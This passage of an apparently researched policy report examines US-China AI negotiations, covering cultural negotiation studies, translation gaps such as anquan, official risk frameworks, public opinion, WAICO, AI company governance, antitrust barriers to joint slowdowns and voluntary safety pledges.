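The difference in joint gains was about 0.5 standard deviations in the first round and 1.15 in the recorded round, which is large for this kind of research. The groups still overlapped. If joint gains were normally distributed, a randomly chosen American pair would have achieved higher joint gains than a randomly chosen Indian pair about 63 percent of the time in the first round and 79 percent in the recorded round.

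Gunia and colleagues attributed the gap to trust. In their view, Indians have less need to trust individuals because they can usually count on family and community to punish cheats, but a negotiation offers no such protection. The data support only part of this explanation. Less trusting managers reported making more offers and arguments, but trust had no significant relationship with asking and answering questions. Managers from both countries did better when they asked and answered more, and nationality no longer had a significant effect once the researchers controlled for these tactics. One group of Indian managers already knew each other, but they neither trusted each other more nor achieved higher joint gains, which is modest evidence against the common advice to build a relationship first.

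The experiment most relevant to the US-China talks is in *Dignity, face, and honor cultures* (Aslani, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues, 2016). It compared same-country pairs from the United States, China and Qatar in a face-to-face simulation about starting a new business relationship. The United States represented dignity cultures, in which people judge themselves by their own goals. China represented face cultures, in which self-worth depends on whether others think a person is fulfilling a social role, and Qatar represented honour cultures, in which self-worth depends heavily on the reputation of the person and the family.

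The participants were undergraduates from prestigious universities, according to *International business negotiation*, an interview two of the researchers gave to IÉSEG, their French business school. The Americans shared more information, created more value and divided it more evenly. The Chinese and Qatari students were more competitive, contrary to older theories that people from group-minded societies cooperate more. Jingjing Yao, one of the researchers, said that people in China value harmony among friends and family but behave more aggressively in new business relationships. He added that they may expect one side to win and the other to lose, because it matters to establish who ranks higher. Chinese and American officials have negotiated with each other for more than fifty years, so an experiment with strangers may not describe them.

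Broad cultural labels have not predicted joint gains well. *Culture and negotiation strategy*, by Adair, Brett and colleagues, measured five values and norms in France, Russia, Japan, Hong Kong, Brazil and the United States. It reported that only one of them, whether people considered it normal to share information in a negotiation, was directly related to joint gains.

The most useful recent study, *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021), combines earlier results from 42 samples with 1,728 pairs of negotiators. Pairs that made more offers covering several issues at once tended to achieve higher joint gains, with a correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Pairs that made more single-issue offers tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.23. The correlation between multi-issue offers and joint gains was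 about the same in non-Western samples (0.35) as in Western ones (0.32).

Yao and colleagues also studied 96 Chinese senior managers and found that those with less trust made more package offers. Managers who made such offers and considered each package as a whole reached better agreements. An experiment that varied trust supported the same explanation. Low trust therefore need not prevent a good deal, because negotiators can learn each other's priorities from the packages they propose. But only two of the samples with data on package offers paired people from different cultures, and in those samples the correlation was 0.14, which could be due to chance.

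### The case against national styles

William Zartman, an American scholar of negotiation, thought national styles explained very little. In *The Practical Negotiator* (1982), he and Maureen Berman argued that negotiation is much the same process everywhere and that cultural differences are mostly matters of style and language. They also argued that diplomats learn from one another, so an international diplomatic culture makes their behaviour more alike. Zartman later complained that researchers often infer a culture from how people behave and then use it to explain the same behaviour.

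USIP has replied that almost all practitioners reject the idea that culture is irrelevant. It accepts that diplomats share a professional culture but argues that American negotiators also bring habits from their country and from agencies such as the State Department. This agreement among practitioners is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who expect a national style are more likely to notice and remember examples. USIP's reply also makes national culture harder to isolate, because if habits come partly from the State Department, reforming the department could change the American style without changing American culture.

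The effects of culture and political system are also hard to separate in China's case. The Council on Geostrategy (2023), a British think tank, describes a system that values loyalty and obedience and in which imagination can be dangerous for a negotiator. An official in such a system has good reason to repeat a prepared position, whatever the local culture. Comparing officials from mainland China with officials from Taiwan would help to distinguish the effects of culture from those of the political system.

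The 42 samples that Yao and colleagues analysed consisted of undergraduates, MBA students, executives or a mixture, and none consisted of diplomats. Only six samples paired people from different cultures, and only one, with 34 pairs of MBA students, paired Americans with mainland Chinese. In a simulation like Gunia and colleagues' cartoon sale, each person negotiates alone and has 75 minutes to reach a deal, whereas officials work in teams, follow instructions and may have months to study a text. Officials can also ask colleagues what the other side probably meant, which should reduce misunderstandings. The experiments still have some value, since Kertzer found that elites and the public behave more alike in experiments than many scholars had assumed.

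Countries grouped as "Eastern" can also differ from one another. Gunia and colleagues cite bargaining games in which Japanese participants showed less trust than American or Chinese participants. Results from Japan or India are therefore a poor guide to how Chinese officials will behave.

### General principles or specific measures first

Practitioners repeatedly report that Chinese negotiators want to agree on general principles first. The Council on Geostrategy says they often announce these principles before talks begin and present them as unshakeable. If this habit extends to AI, Chinese officials will probably try to settle the purpose of the talks before discussing thresholds or tests, while American officials propose practical steps.

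Parts of the public record fit these accounts of national style. After the May summit, Bessent described a specific security measure, while China's foreign ministry spoke of AI's "development and governance". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November Bessent again listed practical steps, namely a warning channel and comparisons of testing methods. Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen were much more general.

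Other parts of the record do not fit the pattern. Both governments' September announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), include the same specific measure, an incident channel, in almost the same words. The American side also accepted general principles. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to build a relationship of strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen was also a general principle.

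It was also the Americans who pressed for particular wording. Trump wanted both countries to say "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but China kept its own term. A government determined to settle concepts first might have resisted more.

Where a difference appears, China's position in AI could explain it just as well as culture. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A government in that position may prefer broad statements to measures that would reveal its weaknesses or limit its progress. The United States might also prefer broad statements if it fell behind.

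Chinese negotiators are not the only ones who start with principles. Zartman and Berman thought negotiators in general tend to agree on a broad formula before working out the details. Philip Mosely, who negotiated with the Soviet Union for the United States in the 1940s, later wrote that American and British officials had relied too much on agreement "in principle" and had neglected the steps needed to carry it out.

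Public announcements are poor evidence of negotiating style because governments write them partly for audiences at home. Better evidence would be the order in which each side made its proposals and whether it refused to discuss some until the other side had accepted others, but neither government has published its drafts.

The order can matter whatever causes it. If Pye was right about how negotiators use principles, Chinese officials could cite the September commitment to fairness and reciprocity against the November chip rule and hold back the incident channel in response. China's defence ministry did something similar in February 2023, when it declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue. If China treated the AI channel the same way, the channel might be unavailable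 in the kind of crisis the two governments want it for.

Starting with specific measures also has difficulties. The analysts VOA interviewed proposed different triggers for the incident channel. Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country, whereas Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a government database but did no damage could meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. The two governments might spend months on this question if they began with it, but if they postponed it, they would have a channel without having agreed when to use it.

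Yao and colleagues' results suggest trying packages that include both, such as a promise of fast warnings in exchange for a rule that neither side has to disclose how its models work. Each government could then learn what the other values without asking it to reveal its priorities first. In September, though, Bessent kept chip export controls out of the AI discussion. This protected the controls from Chinese demands but removed the issue on which the United States probably has the most to offer.

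## How governments and publics differ on what the risks are

Two governments can agree on an agenda and still make no progress because they worry about different dangers or use the same words to mean different things.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

English-speaking specialists usually distinguish AI safety, which means preventing harm from systems that malfunction or escape control, from AI security, which means stopping people who attack, steal or misuse them. Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both. Chinese speakers can add a qualifier to distinguish them, but official texts often leave the meaning ambiguous.

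English versions of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen describe the risks differently. One account from the state news agency Xinhua says he warned of AI safety risks, while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the agency as saying "security risks". Both are probably translations of *anquan*. An American reader might take the first to mean runaway models and the second to mean hackers.

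The Chinese term can also cover politics. China's official concept of national security includes political security, which means above all protecting Communist Party rule. If the two governments agreed to report serious "*anquan* incidents", American officials might expect reports of events such as an AI agent escaping its test environment. Chinese officials could also include a chatbot that helped people organise a protest, which American officials would be unlikely to consider an incident.

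"Controllable" is ambiguous too. In Chinese technology policy, "secure and controllable" has long described equipment that foreign suppliers cannot cut off or exploit. A Chinese call for controllable AI may therefore be about reducing dependence on American chips as well as keeping humans in charge of a model.

Britain and the United States have made political use of the distinction between "safety" and "security", which the Chinese word *anquan* blurs. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration removed "safety" from its own institute's name four months later. The British institute's old and new names would be identical in a Chinese translation that used *anquan* for both words.

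### What "super intelligence" includes

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for a system that far exceeds people at almost everything. Trump used it for AI in general when he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that all US government documents would adopt the term. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound "fake", according to Khaama Press' *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*.

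The change leaves American officials without a separate word for the systems that worry researchers most. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that in November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on "artificial superintelligence". She meant a future technology, but in the administration's vocabulary she was asking to ban AI. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding, which requires human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", is ambiguous for the same reason. It covers target-recognition software already in use if SI has the administration's broad meaning, but may not cover anything that an army has if SI has the researchers' meaning.

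Trump wrote after the September talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new name for AI, but Beijing kept its own term. China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American choice, that AI was still advancing, and that the parties could "seek consensus in light of how the process may evolve", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

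Beijing may have wanted to avoid a name that Trump had tied to winning a race. Another reason may be that its existing rules all refer to artificial intelligence.

### What official texts count as a danger

Governments set out their concerns more fully in laws and strategies than in summit statements. Four texts give a fair picture of the main positions:

| Text | Dangers it stresses | Legal force |
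|---|---|---|
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Prohibited content, cyberattacks, help with weapons, social disruption, loss of control | Guidance |
| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | Unequal access to AI, loss of sovereignty, unsafe systems | Diplomatic proposal |
| America's AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Losing the lead to China, heavy regulation, cyber and biological attacks, ideological bias | Policy |
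| EU AI Act (2024) | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and large-scale risks from the most capable models | Law |

The Chinese framework, which a national standards committee published, is closer to Western safety research than many outsiders might expect. It sorts risks into those within the technology, those from its use, and wider effects on society. It covers loss of human control over an advanced system and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. These appear alongside ordinary concerns about content and employment, so a foreign negotiator cannot learn from the framework alone which dangers Chinese officials would make concessions to prevent.

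The American plan also addresses some catastrophic risks. It calls for government testing of advanced models for cyber and biological dangers, and for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. But it presents regulation as a threat to American leadership, and directs officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

The two governments' requirements on political content conflict. China's rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". The American plan calls for government testers to check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. A model could therefore pass a Chinese content test by giving answers that an American evaluator would record as faults. The two governments would do better to leave such content out of any shared test.

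EU law comes closest to supplying definitions that negotiators could borrow. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under a code of practice, developers of the most capable models should assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the Act excludes military uses, and China and the United States would be unlikely to accept its reference to European fundamental rights.

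### How much the American and Chinese documents overlap

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of Chinese and American texts on AI. Researchers fluent in both languages read 44 documents in the original, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. The documents included laws, government policies, draft laws by Chinese scholars, and company papers. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to see how each country describes AI to its own people.

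The team labelled passages by the risk or policy they discussed, which produced 241 Chinese and 189 American extracts. Two authors independently judged how much the countries agreed on each topic. They rated overlap as strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings or priorities.

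| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting a range of interested groups |
| Moderate | Fragility in unusual conditions, bias, opaque models, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, registration, watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on data or computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

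Agreement was strongest where governments had little to lose by agreeing, such as on making systems reliable, which nobody opposes, and on consulting experts, which is a small commitment. Limits on computing power, which an agreement to slow AI development might depend on, were among the areas of weak overlap.

Moderate overlap can also hide a practical difference, as it does with chemical weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked research institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", a heading that also covered gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 executive order focused instead on how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already do with the internet. A model that recites a dangerous formula found in any textbook might fail the Chinese test and pass the American one, while a model that solves a weapon-maker's production problems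 without naming a banned substance might do the reverse. If officials compare testing methods, as Bessent expects, they will have to establish what each test measures before they can interpret the scores.

The documents had more in common on the theft of model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. The study therefore suggested official talks on keeping advanced AI from non-state groups and on which dangerous capabilities to test for. It also proposed separate technical discussions about commercial product safety, where secrecy matters less.

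The mix of sources could affect these results. Companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese extracts, while the executive branch supplied 85 percent of the American ones, so some comparisons are between a Chinese company and the US government. The team settled disagreements about labels through discussion and did not calculate a statistical measure of how consistently its members labelled the texts.

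The documents also date from April 2024 or earlier, and the American side of the comparison relies heavily on the executive order that Trump revoked. The two countries' priorities have probably changed since then. Siddiqui and colleagues found that loss of control was a much more common topic in the United States, but China's new framework gives it more attention. The countries may now differ more on bias, because the 2025 American plan ordered officials to remove references to diversity and inclusion from federal guidance on AI risk.

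### What people think of AI

Surveys usually find more optimism about AI in China and India than in the United States and much of Europe, though the size of the difference depends on the question. For its *AI Monitor 2024*, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether they agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about their feelings and about regulation, but could not include China. A Gallup poll reported in The Western Journal's *Trump Attempts to Officially Give AI a New 'Much More Accurate' Name* (2026) has more recent figures for the United States.

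| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos 2024 | Do AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks? | Yes: China 83%, United States 39%, Netherlands 36% |
| Pew 2025 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | More concerned: United States 50%, Italy 50%, South Korea 16% |
| Pew 2025 | Do you trust your own country to regulate AI effectively? | Yes: India 89%, United States 44% |
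| Gallup 2026 | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? | United States: more harm 39%, more good 9% |

The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good has risen from 31 percent a year earlier. South Korea's result shows that wealth and democracy alone do not explain public worry about AI.

People can be optimistic about AI and still want limits on it. In 2023, researchers and technology executives called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A group led by the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi then surveyed 566 people in China about the proposal. About 27 percent supported the pause, but about 91 percent wanted safety and ethics rules for every large model. The survey was small and conducted online, so it cannot represent the country, but the answers suggest that many respondents wanted AI development to continue under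 supervision.

A study of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), found a similar combination. In emerging economies, 57 percent of people were ready to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies, yet 70 percent of all respondents thought regulation was necessary. About three-quarters supported international laws. This support was easy to express because the survey did not ask people to accept slower growth or a rival's advantage in return.

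AI experts expect more benefit from AI than the public does. When Pew surveyed Americans and US-based AI experts in 2024, 56 percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. But majorities of both groups (56 percent of experts and 58 percent of the public) worried more that government would regulate AI too little than too much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an international survey of 2,778 AI researchers, found broad support for more safety research. That does not show the researchers would back a treaty, and no well-known survey asks American and Chinese officials the same questions about international limits.

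### Chinese answers and their influence

Chinese survey figures have two likely sources of error. Online panels reach people who are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, as Ipsos warns about its own samples in China and several other countries. Some respondents may also hide opinions they think the government would dislike.

Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg measured the second problem in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019) with a list experiment. People in one randomly chosen group see a few harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. Another group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60 percent of people must agree with the extra statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer to it. They found that support for the Chinese government was roughly 25 percentage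 points higher when they asked directly than when they used the list.

Views on AI products are much less sensitive than views on the government, although the leadership's enthusiasm for AI may discourage some criticism. Even if the Ipsos result were lowered by the full 25 points, 58 percent of Chinese respondents would still see more benefits than drawbacks, well above the American figure. Self-censorship alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and the unrepresentative sample might account for more of it.

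It is less clear that these opinions reach Chinese negotiators. Chinese officials do respond to some public pressure. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 county governments. Counties were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to reply publicly when the message threatened collective action. But officials can settle a local complaint about benefits, whereas most citizens never learn what their government proposed in talks on model testing. Public concern is more likely to affect domestic rules, such as those on AI companions, and to influence the talks through them.

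American opinion hasn't had much visible influence on the talks either. Trump called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, VOA reported, although few Americans agree. The new Congress may respond more to public unease, but its members could do so by regulating companies at home and still distrust an agreement with China.

### The refusal in Paris

Governments can reject the same text for nearly opposite reasons. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 governments and organizations, including China, India, France and the EU, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

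Vice President Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could paralyse AI development (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little to address national security. Stronger security commitments might have won over Britain but made the United States more reluctant.

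China's signature is weak evidence of how much restraint it would accept, because the statement imposed no binding duties. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the call, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI ‘super intelligence’ as leaders jostle over dangers*.

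### What each government wants from talks

The US administration objects more to who would make AI rules than to discussing them. Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a ..." to control AI, and within days agreed to a dialogue with China. Direct talks let Washington choose the subjects and veto the result. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead in AI, and that the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI and "roll those out to the world".

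Beijing prefers the UN as the main forum and presents AI governance as a matter of equality between states. Xi said in July that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. At the UN, China can expect support from many developing countries that want access to the technology. It can seek that support while talking to Washington directly, so it has accepted the bilateral channel despite its stated preference for the UN.

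European governments want binding rules but disagree about how to protect themselves from the two leaders. The same Straits Times report says that Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards, and has announced an AI defence partnership with Washington. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed instead that countries pool money to build a shared open-source model, so that none becomes a "vassal" of a great power.

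For many other governments, the most immediate danger is being left without AI. A country that cannot train an advanced model would lose little under a limit on training, but it may fear that the limit would preserve the leading countries' advantage. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar objection in the 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty asked most countries to renounce nuclear weapons and in return recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A broad AI agreement might likewise need to offer these countries computing power, training or access to models.

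### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an organisation around this demand, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025 with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The number of founding members has since risen to 38. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), which cites the foreign ministry.

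WAICO does not require members to share a political system or set of values. The Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of Western initiatives, requires new members to endorse principles drawn up by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026), a commentary in Perfil by a former G20 negotiator, points out that some of the countries that must endorse these principles had no say in writing them.

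In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference by scoring 15 AI institutions and texts. They added each one's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU AI Act −2. Zero is not a neutral midpoint, though, because an institution that fully stressed all five themes would score +1 (3 − 2). WAICO's score also rests on China's early statements about it, because the study came out before countries signed the agreement.

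The agreement gives each member one vote. Members try to reach consensus but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority, according to the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik in Kommersant. With 38 members voting, a decision would need 26 votes, and the United States would have one if it joined. The organisation deals only with civilian AI and has no permanent independent body of scientific experts, so it is poorly suited to checking limits on the most dangerous systems. It is better designed for training officials and coordinating standards.

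No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) reports that Brazil is a founding member but is also preparing a law similar to the EU's. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance. Sytnik writes that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. If Washington carries this out, governments that mainly want access to AI may have to treat a technical question about standards as a choice between the US and China.

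### Do stated norms follow interests?

A sceptic would say that governments choose whatever principles suit their position. The country leading in AI rejects outside control, its closest competitor calls for equality, and countries without advanced models ask for a share. The first nuclear talks are a clear precedent. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each described its own plan as the way to peace. The United States, which alone had the bomb, proposed to give it up only after international controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed to ban and destroy existing bombs first.

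Bessent's remark that there would be no talks if China were ahead supports this view. Sheehan (2026) also supports it in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, where he expects national and political self-interest to guide both governments' decisions on safety. He therefore recommends exchanges that help each country protect itself, whatever the other does. He also warns against loosening chip controls in return for more safety work by China, because a government that does the work only to win a concession may do it half-heartedly.

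But a country's rank in AI cannot explain all of these positions, because values and political institutions also help determine what a government thinks its interests are. The United States led in AI under both Biden and Trump, yet Biden required safety reports from developers and Trump revoked the requirement. Sheehan notes that China's first AI rules grew out of its controls on online information, and they burden the companies China needs to catch up. A ruling party that fears losing control of information will see a chatbot's political answers as a threat whether its country is first or second in AI.

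Principles can also have more effect than the governments adopting them expected. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 mainly to secure acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. The Act also contained promises on human rights, and dissidents in Moscow, Prague and elsewhere soon formed groups to hold their governments to them. A vague sentence about human control of AI could be useful in the same way, but only where people are free to cite it or brave enough to do so anyway.

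Negotiators can find out how much of a disagreement is about the meaning of words by discussing specific cases. They could ask each side separately whether it would report a stolen model, an agent that entered a foreign network without doing damage, and a chatbot that spread a false rumour about a bank. If the answers match, they can base the definition on those cases without using the terms "safety", *anquan* or "super intelligence". If one side says it would never report the stolen model, better translation won't resolve that disagreement.

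## How AI companies make and break commitments

Many of the promises AI companies have made about training and releasing their models are voluntary. How far others can rely on such a promise depends on who can make it for the company, who can withdraw it, and how much keeping it would disadvantage the company against competitors that have promised less.

### Who can bind a company

In most companies shareholders elect the board and the board appoints the chief executive, so a company's promises last as long as its voting shareholders want them to. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to give some power to people with other priorities. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue directors for neglecting that purpose.

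Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic said the trustees could choose a majority of the board. They do not run the company, but they could replace directors who ignored its purpose. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust is a check on the company only as long as no such majority opposes it.

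OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors and can remove them. At the time, the Foundation held about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety questions. But nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been supervising themselves.

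Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta because he casts around 60 percent of shareholder votes. He owns about 13 percent of the company, but most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can commit Meta to a safety practice without persuading other shareholders, and they cannot stop him from dropping it. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI, now part of SpaceX.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, can promise only what Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, allows. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still together hold just over half the shareholder votes. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for more legal independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without their getting it.

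Some Chinese AI companies also have a dominant founder, such as Liang Wenfeng, who controls DeepSeek and financed it from his hedge fund. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, has several state-backed investors. Communist Party rules call for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, though in private firms the party organisation does not usually choose the managers. The state can also take a small stake with special rights, as it has in a subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Foreigners may therefore find it hard to tell whether a Chinese company's promise reflects its own decision or official policy.

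### How company leaders get their posts, and who can push them

Most heads of leading AI companies got the job by founding the company. Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. Sam Altman and Musk were among OpenAI's founders, and Hassabis joined Google when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Pichai, who rose through Google's management, is an exception. This route favours people who want to build advanced AI, since someone who thought it too dangerous would be unlikely to start such a company or find investors for it.

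Staff can make a company's leaders reverse a decision if enough of them are ready to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not have kept the company going without its staff. Employees do not always press for caution. Many at OpenAI owned a stake in the business and would have lost money if it had collapsed.

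In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI.

Recruitment also puts pressure on competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it, and he calls this a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason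 to say they admire its safety practices. Other companies could overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits as a result.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If several companies want to slow down but none wants to do so alone, they could agree to slow down together, though that agreement might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Companies that break the Act can face private lawsuits for three times the damage they caused.

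A safety motive might not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was harmful.

Antitrust authorities have acted against carmakers for agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American manufacturers for jointly delaying pollution controls, and the settlement barred them from doing it again. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement among AI companies to hold back a hazardous technology would differ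 from these cases, in which the carmakers held back a safeguard. A court might take that difference into account, but no company can be sure of it in advance.

American law leaves some room for cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets courts weigh the benefits of joint research against its harms, and limits damages for companies that notify the authorities. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. Joint research on safety testing would fit the Act better than a promise by three companies not to train larger models before July. Companies can also legally campaign together for a law that would slow all of them. China's competition law similarly bans agreements to restrict new technology, with exceptions, so a pact between American and Chinese companies could need approval in both countries.

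In September 2026 Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let leading AI companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers (*Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, PYMNTS). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

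Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes the economic argument behind this suspicion. A company that accepts a costly rule gains an advantage if the state then imposes the same rule on its rivals. For example, an outside evaluator that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half from one with $100 million. Amodei's answer is to apply the law only to companies whose models are among the most capable. This would exempt small companies until they caught up, when the cost might matter most to them.

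### What the companies have promised

Companies have signed five main sets of pledges since 2023:

| Pledge | Signatories | Main content | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023–24) | 16 companies, mostly American | Testing, information sharing, security, public reporting | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 at first, later 20, including China's Zhipu | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks are too high | None |
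| Chinese AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | 17 Chinese companies at first, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu | Safety teams, testing, data security, transparency | None |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Most large Western developers, but not Meta; xAI signed one chapter | Transparency, copyright, safety and security | Voluntary, but fines for breaking the law behind it |
| White House Accord (29 September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls and outside evaluation | None |

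In the Seoul commitments, companies made one of their strongest promises, which was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks (Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*). But each company sets its own threshold for an unacceptable risk, so it can keep the promise by setting the threshold high. The first signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*). Zhipu signed, so at least one Chinese company had made the same promise as its American competitors.

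An industry alliance with close links to the Chinese government organised the Chinese pledges. They resemble the Western ones on testing and security teams but include no promise to stop. Zhipu signed both the Chinese and the Seoul commitments, so the stricter Seoul wording applies to it but not to DeepSeek.

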